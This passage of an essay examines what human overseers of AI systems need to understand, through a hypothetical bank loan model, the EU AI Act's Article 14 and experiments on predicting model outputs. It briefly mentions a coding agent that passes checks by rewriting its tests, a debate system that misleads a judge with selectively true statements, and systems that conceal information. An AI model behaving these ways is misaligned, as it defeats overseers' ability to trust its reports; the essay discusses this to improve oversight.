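They also propose a defence that lets the opponent challenge the average error over many steps as well as a single report. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not a steady shift. Under this rule, an honest system still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, and a system whose shift is big enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more checking.

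The proofs measure how much a debate reveals about the hidden hypothesis. They do not show that anyone would notice it or form a false belief, and no human judges took part. The bridge is therefore an illustration, not a finding. Still, it is clear without the mathematics that different sets of true statements can support the same verdict. An officer might read 100 correct refusals, each with a true remark about the risks of road haulage, and wrongly conclude that the bank should avoid hauliers. Checking each verdict and remark would not reveal the problem.

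### The argument for understanding reasons

The opposite position also rests on several premises:

1. A system that is right for bad reasons is likely to go wrong on new kinds of case.
2. To correct a system, people need to know what to change.
3. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing when they make it.
4. Overseers have to deal with new kinds of case, correct the system and take responsibility for decisions.
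5. So overseers need to understand the system's reasons.

To support the first premise, Robbins imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move happens to be the best available, but nobody who knew his reason would take his advice on the next one. The refusal of the haulage firm was similar, because a model that overlooks unpaid tax will sooner or later approve a firm that owes some.

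A defender of correct outputs can reply that the bank should test the model on more cases. This would work if someone thought to include healthy firms with unpaid tax, and Novak has a reason to include them because of what she saw when she reran the file. Understanding matters less for the fraud detector, because customers report its false alarms within hours. With business loans, the bank may not discover for years, if ever, that it should have refused a firm.

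Some overseers are better able to correct or challenge a system's outputs if they understand its reasons. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Anyone could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but the causes of most errors are less obvious, and developers who know them have a better chance of fixing the errors. Similarly, applicants who appeal against a bank's decision need to know its reasoning if they object to that reasoning, though they need only the data it used if they are disputing a fact.

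Buijsman admits that knowing the cause may not help much, because developers can often do little except retrain a system on different data. A loan officer who only accepts or overrules individual recommendations does not have to repair anything, and to overrule one she needs to know only that it is wrong.

### Responsibility for a decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend the third premise in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose someone turns on a light and, through a freak fault in the wiring, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light, but not for the electrocution, because she could not have known she was causing it.

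They apply this to Herbert, a manager who uses an AI system to help choose among job applicants. He rejects April, a Black woman, because the system recommends it. The system has marked her down for her race and gender, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert has no reason to suspect bias. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination.

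The developers may not be to blame either. They often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, which makes some biases hard to test for. April has suffered an injustice, and there may be nobody she can fairly blame. Baum and colleagues think this is unjust, and that managers who can't be blamed have less reason to be careful. If the system had shown Herbert that it relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might have realised that these were standing in for her race and been able to take responsibility.

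In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its own. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that a recommendation without reasons is pointless when Herbert agrees with it and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when he disagrees.

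The first half of this conclusion seems too quick. If Herbert and the system reach the same view independently, he has more reason to be confident in it. The second half depends on how much he knows about the system's record. If it had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements, he could sensibly defer to it without knowing its reasons. Baum and colleagues accept this reply for some cases, but point out that the person and the system may have equally good records, or that nobody may be able to establish a record. A company rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, but the bank can check any recommendation against its lending rules. Their argument is therefore stronger for hiring than for lending by fixed rules.

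They also allow exceptions, though not for autonomous weapons. When a self-driving car has a fraction of a second to react, there is no time to explain anything to a person, and the car may be safer without human involvement. Film recommendations matter too little to justify the effort of explaining them.

### Whether accurate systems lead to good decisions

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations, because an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With advice from a system that was 86% accurate, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed.

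People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters helped by a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate.

The same thing could happen at the bank. The model alone is right on 950 of the 1,000 applications. If officers overruled 10 of its wrong recommendations but also 20 of its right ones, the number of correct decisions would fall to 940. The second premise of the argument from reliability would then be false, because adding an accurate model to a procedure that includes officers would not make the procedure as accurate as the model.

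Explanations may not help, however. In most of the studies Buijsman reviews, the usual kinds of explanation made little difference to people's decisions. He replies that those explanations also failed to help people predict the system, so the studies did not test the effects of real understanding. That is fair, but his case then rests on a few experiments with more encouraging results and on his general argument that people probably would not take the trouble to explain important decisions to one another if it did no good.

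He adds that explanations help people correct mistakes after a decision, through appeals and investigations. Testing a system's accuracy before it goes into use doesn't measure this benefit. But he concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results after accounting for all this, outcomes provide no reason to replace it with a less accurate one that people can explain. Someone who cares only about outcomes would also have to consider whether the bank in the example should remove the officers and let the model decide.

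Buijsman proposes changing what the AI system does. He describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a patient had further tests if either found something suspicious. A health insurer used a system to pay the strongest claims automatically and passed the rest to staff, who decided without its advice. In each case, a person can explain the decision that most needs explaining without explaining the AI system.

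The bank could copy the insurer by approving the strongest applications automatically and leaving the rest to its officers. Every refused firm would then get reasons from a person. But Novak's rerun suggests that the model approves firms with healthy cash flow and unpaid tax. No officer would see those approvals unless the bank checked a sample.

### Knowing what the system knew

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes an intermediate position. It calls for informed oversight, in which the overseer has all the information the system had that is relevant to judging its output. Suppose a coding agent's program passes every test because the agent rewrote the tests. An informed overseer would know this and reject the program, even though she would have approved it from the test results alone. She does not need to follow the agent's internal computation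 or predict what it will do next.

Informed oversight would also help the judge in the bridge debate, who would know what evidence the winning system had left out. But the standard is hard to meet, because someone has to get the information from a system that may not disclose it unprompted.

The stated limit of this approach is that it does not cover harms the system did not predict, because an overseer cannot learn about a danger from a system that had no information about it. In the haulage firm's case, an officer who had only the model's information would also have mistaken £21,000 for the yearly cash flow. Novak did better because she opened the accounts and found an error the model had made. Informed oversight therefore protects better against systems that conceal things than against systems that make mistakes.

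### Which aim suits which task

Securing correct outputs is the better aim when mistakes come to light quickly and new cases resemble old ones. It also suits cases where an output only leads to a further check. Robbins mentions systems that classify moles as possibly cancerous, where a positive finding leads to a biopsy. Dermatologists find it hard to say exactly what a malignant mole looks like, so it would be odd to demand more of the software. One such system performed poorly on dark skin, but the remedy is to measure its accuracy separately for different groups of patients, which doesn't require an explanation. People may also have to settle for correct outputs when the work is too large for them to follow, as in the software debate.

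Understanding is the better aim when the person affected is owed reasons, such as someone refused a loan or a job. It is also better when mistakes stay hidden for a long time, when circumstances change, or when overseers must repair the system or decide when to stop using it.

Some of the bank's tasks need only correct outputs, while others need an understanding of reasons. An approved firm is unlikely to ask for reasons, and the bank can estimate how many approvals are wrong by checking a random sample against its rules. When it refuses a firm, officers need reasons they can give the applicant. Even if most officers do not understand the model well, at least one person at the bank should understand it well enough to notice that quarterly accounts and unpaid tax cause problems.

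### Understanding when there are no errors to catch

So far the case for understanding has depended largely on AI making mistakes. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) consider a task that AI carries out and checks so reliably that human intervention would not improve the result, and they think people would still have reasons to understand it. They mention the AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The month before, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned that using mathematical problems as AI benchmarks can put producing solutions ahead of human understanding.

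Zhu and colleagues give four rationales for understanding:

- Reflective agency means working out what to pursue. Someone who understands where different careers would lead may change her mind about which one she wants.
- Effective action means achieving a goal that people have already accepted. An engineer who understands why a program fails can fix it.
- Collective governance means making decisions together and holding people to account for them. Representatives of a community need to understand who would benefit from a public investment and who would bear the risks.
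- Epistemic value is the value of understanding for its own sake, as when someone studies a proof written by AI out of curiosity.

Catching errors belongs under effective action, so the other three rationales would still apply even if the system never made a mistake. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a community chooses between energy projects with the help of AI forecasts that are accurate enough for the purpose. At first people want the project that produces the most energy. After exploring the consequences, some of them decide that they care more about preserving land. They now have a better idea of what they want, though they haven't corrected any error in the forecasts. An accurate forecast could not have done this for them, because they had not yet decided what they wanted it to help them achieve.

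The argument is convincing when people want to satisfy their curiosity or choose goals, since a person who hands over the understanding no longer has what she wanted. It is less clear how much understanding collective governance requires. Zhu and colleagues think a group can manage without everyone understanding everything, if its members understand different parts and know whom to ask. They also warn that understanding does not give anyone the authority to decide, and that an institution that makes people responsible without giving them enough control may be setting them up to take the blame.

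Understanding also takes time and money that the institution could use for something else. Zhu and colleagues accept that it can't be pursued "without regard to cost or consent", and that people may reasonably choose to delegate. Testing what employees understand can turn into surveillance, and people with less time or education may be excluded. Among other things, they suggest scheduling the learning separately from the work. A company could install a repair as soon as the AI system had checked it, and an engineer could reconstruct the fault afterwards. They admit that the learning might then never happen, because there would always be something more urgent to do. They support the proposal with two hypothetical cases and have not yet measured whether it improves anyone's understanding.

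At the bank, the time needed depends mostly on how many files officers examine as closely as Novak did. At 20 minutes each, all 1,000 files would take about 333 hours, and a sample of 50 files would take about 17. The sample might be enough for officers to learn the model's most common mistakes, but it would catch few of the 50 errors directly.

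## Specifying what an overseer must understand

If a bank simply tells its loan officers to understand the model, any officer can claim to understand it, and the bank has no agreed way of showing otherwise. To turn this instruction into a requirement, the bank must decide what officers should be able to do, and how well they have to do it before they may oversee the model.

### What the job needs

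Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and only one, epistemic access, is directly about understanding. An officer can understand the model perfectly and still be ineffective because the software doesn't apply her overrides, because the work is so dull that she can't concentrate, or because she wants to turn away applicants of a certain race. A test of understanding can therefore show, at most, that one condition holds. The conditions also affect one another. Exhaustion and time pressure reduce how much people take in, so an officer who does well on a test may do worse at the end of a long day.

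Sterz and colleagues also make sufficient knowledge a condition of moral responsibility, so a bank that blames its officers for wrong loans assumes they know enough. The researchers deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different jobs require different knowledge, and they treat how much a particular job requires as an open question.

What an overseer must understand depends partly on the overseer's goal. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means overriding bad outputs while leaving good ones alone, ideally so that the person and the system together do better than either alone. An officer who catches most of the model's errors but overrules even more of its correct recommendations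 is good at error detection but fails at synergy.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues quote the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, in which two provisions concern understanding a system. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, well enough to monitor it for anomalies, and they must be able to interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. The remaining provisions require that overseers have the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

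The Article sets no required level of understanding and prescribes no test. Its provisions apply only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so someone has to decide case by case what an overseer needs to know. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Article is very specific about a stop button, very vague about limitations, and never mentions understanding a system's input. An officer would have had to check the input to discover that £21,000 was a quarterly figure. The word "interpret" is also ambiguous. In one sense, an officer interprets a refusal correctly if she knows that the model is advising against the loan, even if she has no idea why.

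European standards bodies are supposed to fill in some of the detail, but a court could still decide that a company which followed their standards had not made oversight effective.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging the creditworthiness of individuals, so a bank that lends only to companies may fall outside these duties. It would still need its own standard if it wanted its officers to catch errors.

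### Six abilities

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing understanding as a set of abilities, much as Hills does, but with a list made for AI systems. The list draws on philosophy, psychology, education and research on how people work with machines. The paper connects the abilities to social goals such as fairness, whereas the last column of the table matches each ability with a duty at the bank.

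| Ability | What the person can do | Duty it serves at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output stands for | Reading a recommendation and recording it correctly |
| Assessing | Judge when an output, or the system as a whole, is inadequate | Accepting or overruling a recommendation |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with a given input | Choosing which files to examine closely |
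| Intervening | Change the input or the system to get a chosen result | Telling a refused firm what to change, or repairing the model |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output, or how the system works | Giving a refused firm the real reason, or reporting a fault |
| Designing | Specify a system's parts and how they work together to meet set requirements | Replacing the model with one whose workings the bank can defend |

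An overseer can assess a decision without being able to predict it. For example, an officer can see that it was wrong to approve a firm with overdue tax even if she didn't foresee the approval. Predicting means working out the output from an input, while intervening means working out what change would produce the output someone wants. People can learn to predict a system just by watching it for long enough, but to intervene they usually need to know which features matter. To explain the system, they must also put that knowledge into words.

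Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher ones tend to be more demanding. The order is not strict, since an engineer who could explain the haulage firm's refusal might be unable to assess it. Not everyone should aim for the top. In the paper's hiring example, a rejected applicant needs to assess whether the system treated her fairly. An auditor must also predict whether it will keep treating people fairly, and a developer must be able to change it if it doesn't.

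Researchers have tested most of these abilities. To test assessing, the LIME study had people choose between classifiers that were equally accurate but relied on different strategies. To test predicting, Piltaver and colleagues asked people what a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, would conclude about a given case. To test intervening, they asked which of the case's values would have to change for the tree to give a different answer. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment on designing, probably because it is so hard.

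Speith and colleagues propose that the examiner ask people to rephrase an explanation, or to make predictions about a range of altered cases, to catch those who are only repeating the explanation or making lucky guesses. They accept that some people will understand more than they can show, because they want a usable measure and do not claim to have defined understanding.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would aim directly at goals such as fairness rather than at understanding. For the bank, that would mean counting wrong loans and ignoring what officers know. Speith and colleagues answer that many goals depend on the same few abilities, so those abilities are worth identifying separately. Their answer is strongest when something has gone wrong, because the bank could learn from a count of wrong loans that its oversight was failing, but not whether the officers were unable to foresee the model's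 errors or had no time to look for them.

### The parts of a requirement

An ability is still not a requirement, because "able to predict the model" doesn't specify who must predict it, on which loans, or with what help. Zhu and colleagues list what a complete requirement should state:

- the rationale, which here means the reason for wanting the understanding;
- the recipient, or the person who must have it;
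- the object, or what she must understand;
- the scope and depth;
- the support she may use;
- the evidence that would show she has succeeded, where a test is appropriate;
- the budget;
- the conditions for revising the requirement, and who has the authority to revise it.

Anyone who sets a test must also specify the task, the permitted tools, the criteria, the assessor and the events that would require a new test. In one of the paper's examples, a plant operator uses approved records to interpret an unfamiliar condition, identifies the limit that applies and justifies calling in a specialist. The assessor agrees the criteria before the exercise begins, so no one can lower the standard once the results are known.

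Parts of the requirement can conflict. An explanation that is enough to correct one file, such as "that figure is for a quarter", may omit what an officer needs to anticipate the next error. Zhu and colleagues therefore want the requirement to specify which purpose comes first. They also want the record of a test to include its date, scope and uncertainty, so that nobody treats it as a general certificate of competence. An officer who takes on new duties may need a new test even if the software hasn't changed.

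### How much is enough

The template has a space for the pass mark but no guidance on choosing one. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that every overseer's role has a minimum level of task understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person working with AI must retain at least this much understanding for her oversight to be meaningful. Below the threshold, she still approves outputs but can no longer govern them.

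Lin and colleagues define the threshold by three capacities. Verification means checking more than whether an output sounds plausible, as Novak did when she compared the £21,000 figure with the accounts. Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails or misleads. A loan officer, for example, would need to work out herself whether a firm's cash flow covers its repayments. Boundary awareness means recognising when to stop and refer a case to someone else, for instance when the accounts are in a format nobody has checked the model on. Strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another, so averaging the three would give the wrong score.

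Some proposed checks test people without AI assistance. For example, a software engineer diagnoses bugs that an examiner has planted, or a doctor reviews patient records containing deliberate errors. These checks aim to show whether people can still reason when the assistance is missing or in dispute. Most of them test understanding of the subject more than understanding of the system's reasons. A credit specialist who had never seen the model's recommendation might pass easily without knowing that the model overlooks overdue tax.

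Lin and colleagues claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of declining gradually. While the AI works well, it makes up for what its users have forgotten, and nobody notices the loss until an anomaly requires users to reconstruct what happened. This explains why people might discover the loss suddenly, but it doesn't show that the ability disappears suddenly, because a slow decline that nobody measured would look the same when the anomaly occurred.

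The paper gives no evidence for where the threshold lies. Its graph of human understanding falling below a critical line is an illustration not based on data, and the appendix calls for studies of which capacities decline under which kinds of assistance. The bank could investigate this directly by giving the same files, with planted errors, to officers with a wide range of test scores. If the number of errors they caught dropped sharply below a certain score, the bank would have found something like a threshold. If the number fell steadily as scores fell, the bank would have to choose a pass mark by comparing the cost of missed errors with the cost of training.

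How much an overseer must understand should depend on what they are deciding, and some decisions require much more than a minimum. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that when people need very high confidence in a system that poses significant risks, testing alone is not enough, and they must also thoroughly understand its internal design and operation. Nobody could currently meet that standard for a large neural network, and a loan officer who can overrule one recommendation at a time doesn't need to.

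The bank also has to plan for the possibility that people in a role cannot reach the minimum. Lin and colleagues give three options: redesign how those people work with the system, narrow the role, or make somebody else responsible. They think an institution that does none of these is keeping a person in place mainly to take the blame.

### Understanding statements

An assessor can also start from what the overseer believes she understands. Assurance cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that they can become detached from the understanding people need to make responsible decisions. Someone might sign a long and careful assurance case without understanding it.

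Bloomfield proposes two linked documents. An Understanding Basis is an argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each participant sets out her own understanding so that others can challenge it. Novak might state that the model mistakes quarterly cash flow for yearly cash flow, that her evidence is a single rerun, and that she would give up the claim if the model handled another firm's quarterly accounts correctly. Bloomfield's method calls this last condition a defeater, a reason that would undermine the claim. The assessor also knows from it which file to show her next.

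*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the Understanding Basis to decisions about whether to deploy the most advanced AI systems. A decision-maker would have to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision well enough to answer for the outcome, and why she framed the decision as she did. A bank that frames its decision only as which model to buy, for example, has already ruled out doing without one.

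The document must also show that the safety argument is coherent, is based on evidence and fact, and either agrees with outside sources or differs from them for stated reasons. Harris's view of the haulage firm would meet the requirement for coherence but not the one for fact.

A statement is easier to fake than a test, because an officer could ask a language model to write a convincing statement. Statements are most useful for choosing the test questions. They also record what an officer thought she knew, which is useful if something later goes wrong.

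### A requirement for the loan officer

The bank wants its officers to catch wrong recommendations without reading every file closely. To know which files to open, an officer needs to predict where the model will go wrong. Asking her to predict the model's recommendations on a random sample of applications would not test this ability. Even if she knew nothing about the model, she would be right about 70% of the time by always answering "approve", and about 95% of the time by applying the lending rules, because the model follows them that often.

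The test therefore needs far more wrong recommendations than officers see at work. Suppose the model was right on 20 of the test's 40 files and wrong on the other 20, with equal numbers of approvals and refusals in each group. An officer who always answered "approve" would score 10 in each group. An officer who knew only the lending rules would score 20 on the files the model got right and 0 on those it got wrong.

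| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rationale | To catch wrong recommendations before the bank acts on them |
| Recipient | Every officer who can accept or overrule the model |
| Object | How the recommendation depends on the cash-flow figure, the period it covers, the repayments and any overdue tax |
| Scope and depth | Business loans, with the current model and lending rules; no knowledge of the network's internal workings |
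| Permitted support | The application, the accounts, the lending rules and a calculator; no reruns, no written reasons from the model and no other AI |
| Task | Predict the model's recommendation on 40 unfamiliar files, with three minutes for each |
| Pass mark | At least 16 of the 20 files where the model was right, and at least 16 of the 20 where it was wrong |
| Assessor | A credit specialist who does not manage the officer and who sets the mark in advance |
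| Budget | Two hours of each officer's time |
| New test | After any change to the model, the lending rules or the officer's duties, and otherwise every year |
| Revision | The head of credit risk may revise the requirement if the model's error rate changes or the bank finds a new kind of error |

The pass mark depends on how many errors the bank is willing to miss. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the bank can tolerate missing 10 of them, its officers must catch the other 40, or 80%. In a test with 20 wrong recommendations, they must therefore catch 16 to pass.

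The other mark limits wasted effort. An officer who is mistaken about 20% of the model's 950 right recommendations will pick out 190 files needlessly. Adding the 40 real errors gives 230 files to read closely, which would take about 77 hours at 20 minutes each. A three-minute look at all 1,000 files would bring the total to 127 hours, compared with 333 hours to read everything closely. If officers spent the same 127 hours closely reading files chosen at random, they would get through 380 and find about 19 errors.

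These figures depend on two assumptions, that officers do as well at work as in the test and that a close reading always reveals an error. The first has to be checked in experiments on oversight itself. The bank chose the tolerance of 10 missed errors, and a bank that made larger loans might choose a lower one.

Chance also affects the results. With only 10 wrong recommendations in the test and a pass mark of 8, an officer who could foresee 60% of them on average would reach the mark about one time in six. With 20 and a mark of 16, she would reach it about one time in twenty. But an officer whose true rate was exactly 80% in both groups would pass only about 40% of the time. The bank might therefore let officers who narrowly fail try again with new files, though this would also let a few more weak officers pass.

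The bank can build the test only from errors it has already found, so a pass is not evidence about kinds of error that nobody has noticed. The bank would need a separate requirement for giving reasons to refused firms, because an officer who can predict a refusal may still be unable to tell the firm what to change.

Harris expects the model to follow the lending rules, so he would do very well on the files where it was right and fail badly on the others. Novak knows the model misreads quarterly accounts and suspects it overlooks overdue tax. She would probably pass if those two faults caused at least 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations. If the model had other common faults she had never seen, she could fail too.

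## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the system

In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the system's output. The bank's test, in which officers predict the model's recommendation on 40 unfamiliar files, is an example. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and the system's output, and predicts how the output would change if the case were different. For instance, an examiner could show an officer the haulage firm's refusal and ask what the model would recommend if the £21,000 figure were £84,000. Researchers call a system simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs, usually with the help of an explanation.

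Both tests require an officer to predict what the model will do, so she can't pass just by finding its reasons sensible, as Harris did. The examiner can compare her prediction with what the model does.

### How to run the test

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both kinds of test in 2017. Other researchers then ran them in many different ways, without measuring how well people could predict the system from the same examples with no explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a stricter procedure. The bank could run a version of it with a control group added:

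1. The examiner picks files that the officers have not seen and runs the model on each one. She divides them into a study set and two test sets of similar difficulty.
2. Officers read the study files with the model's recommendations but no explanations.
3. They predict the recommendations on one test set.
4. They return to the study files, which now come with explanations.
5. They predict the recommendations on the other test set.
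6. A control group does the same, except that its members see no explanations when they return to the study files.

Hase and Bansal gave people the same test cases in both rounds, so the second was no harder than the first, but people may remember their answers. New cases avoid that problem, and any difference in difficulty cancels out if half the officers take the two test sets in the opposite order. The control group shows how much people improve just by practising and rereading the files.

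The counterfactual version doesn't need a study set. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the procedure. The predictor sees the original case, the system's output for it and an altered case, and predicts the system's output for the altered case. The predictor then repeats the prediction with an explanation of the original output. Only the explanation has been added, so it should account for any improvement beyond the effect of practice.

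Forward simulation also tests memory. Hase and Bansal did not let people look back at the study examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A bank could let its officers keep notes during the test, since they would have notes at work.

### Turning predictions into scores

The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy after − accuracy before

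A second formula corrects for what someone could score without understanding anything, for example by giving the same answer every time. That score is the baseline:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A person who predicts everything correctly scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

Suppose a newly hired officer who hasn't yet learned the lending rules takes the test on ordinary files. Always guessing "approve" would score 70%. The officer gets 72% right before she sees explanations and 84% afterwards, a gain of 12 points. Her chance-corrected score rises from (0.72 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 0.07, to (0.84 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 0.47. She therefore began with almost no ability to predict the model, despite her 72% accuracy.

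If officers in the control group improved by 5 points, the explanations would account for only about 7 points of her 12-point gain. The gain could also easily be luck if the test had only 25 files, because going from 72% to 84% would mean getting 21 right instead of 18. Even with 100 files in each round, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points.

The corrected score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. An experienced officer could score about 95% by applying the lending rules. Against that baseline, the new officer's 84% gives a corrected score of −2.2, meaning she would have scored higher by learning the rules and ignoring the explanations. To test officers who know the rules, the bank needs files like those in the 40-file test, on which an officer using only the rules would score 50%.

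In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula but take the predictor's own accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. They call the result normalised simulatability gain. For the new officer it is 0.12 / 0.28, or 0.43, so she made 43% fewer mistakes in her second round than in her first.

### Whether explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The results cover 2,166 predictions the students made about the models' outputs. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. Guessing would have been right about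 50% of the time.

The explanations made a clear difference in only two of 20 comparisons. LIME, which lists the features with the largest effects, raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Showing people a similar example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, with about the same margin. Among 20 comparisons, it would not be surprising for one to appear successful by luck.

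One of the failures shows that an explanation can leave out what the model will do when the input changes. The model had classified a review as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict the result for this one. The model switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 people who had seen various kinds of explanations predicted this.

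Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. They showed 28 students a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. After the students also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance or practice. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

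Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people, but their figures support this only weakly. The effect also varied with how they wrote the related question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added facts to the original question, and from 36% to 40% when they reversed one of its assumptions, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The students' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. For example, one student read that some American pupils qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer and led some students to abandon a correct prediction.

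### How faithful an explanation has to be

An explanation might fail to help because it is unfaithful or because people can't use it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by controlling how faithful the explanations were. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed each a series of wavy lines. A supposed AI put a line in class A if a certain stretch of it contained a peak, and in class B if that stretch contained a valley. A coloured band showed which stretch the AI had used.

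Baer and colleagues used a program instead of a real AI to generate the lines and their classes, so they knew the true reason for every decision. The important stretch of each line was hard to find without the band because the rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size. The band covered the whole stretch for some people, but for others Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

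| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Chance-corrected score (baseline 50%) | People who could name the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.38 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.09 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.05 | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70% overlap than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 15 points. Accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold above which explanations start to help, but people with 70% overlap already scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

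Even completely faithful explanations did not help everyone. Of the 51 people who received them, many stayed near 50%, while 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right. Someone guessing would do that well only about six times in a thousand, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. The average of 69% therefore describes neither half well, and a bank should look at each officer's score as well as the average.

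The experiment had no group without a band, so it can't show whether a badly placed band is useless or harmful. The supposed AI was also always right, so anyone who learned its rule also learned the correct way to classify the lines. In the haulage firm's case, the model's reason differed from the correct one, and an officer would have to keep track of both.

### How people can score well without understanding

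An explanation can reveal the answer. If each test file came with the model's written reasons, an officer who read "inadequate cash flow" would predict a refusal without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the explanations described. The usual remedy is to explain one set of files and test people on another. Baer and colleagues could leave the coloured band on the test lines because it showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley.

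Examiners can check whether an explanation leaks the system's output by showing a few people the explanation without the case and asking them to name the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) develops a score that accounts for such leaks in explanations written by models.

People may also predict from their own view of the case. An officer who decides what the bank should do, and assumes the model will agree, predicts correctly whenever the model is right. Hong and Roth told their students to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. The instruction is sensible, but an examiner can't easily tell whether people followed it. Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by including equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, as the bank's 40-file test does.

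This balance doesn't help if the person makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a bakery has healthy yearly cash flow and owes no tax, but has sent in quarterly accounts. Harris, like the model, mistakes the quarterly figure for a yearly one. He decides that the bank should refuse the loan and predicts that the model will recommend refusal. His prediction is correct, but he doesn't know that the model has made an error. The bank could catch this by asking, for each file, what the model will recommend and what the bank should do. Novak would answer "refuse" and then "approve", while Harris would answer "refuse" to both.

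People can also predict a system correctly without understanding it if the cases are easy. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people predicted a model's outputs accurately before seeing any explanations, which left little room for the explanations to help. Some of Hong and Roth's related questions barely differed from the originals, and students got them right by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. An examiner can try the questions on people who know nothing about the system and replace most of the ones these people answer correctly.

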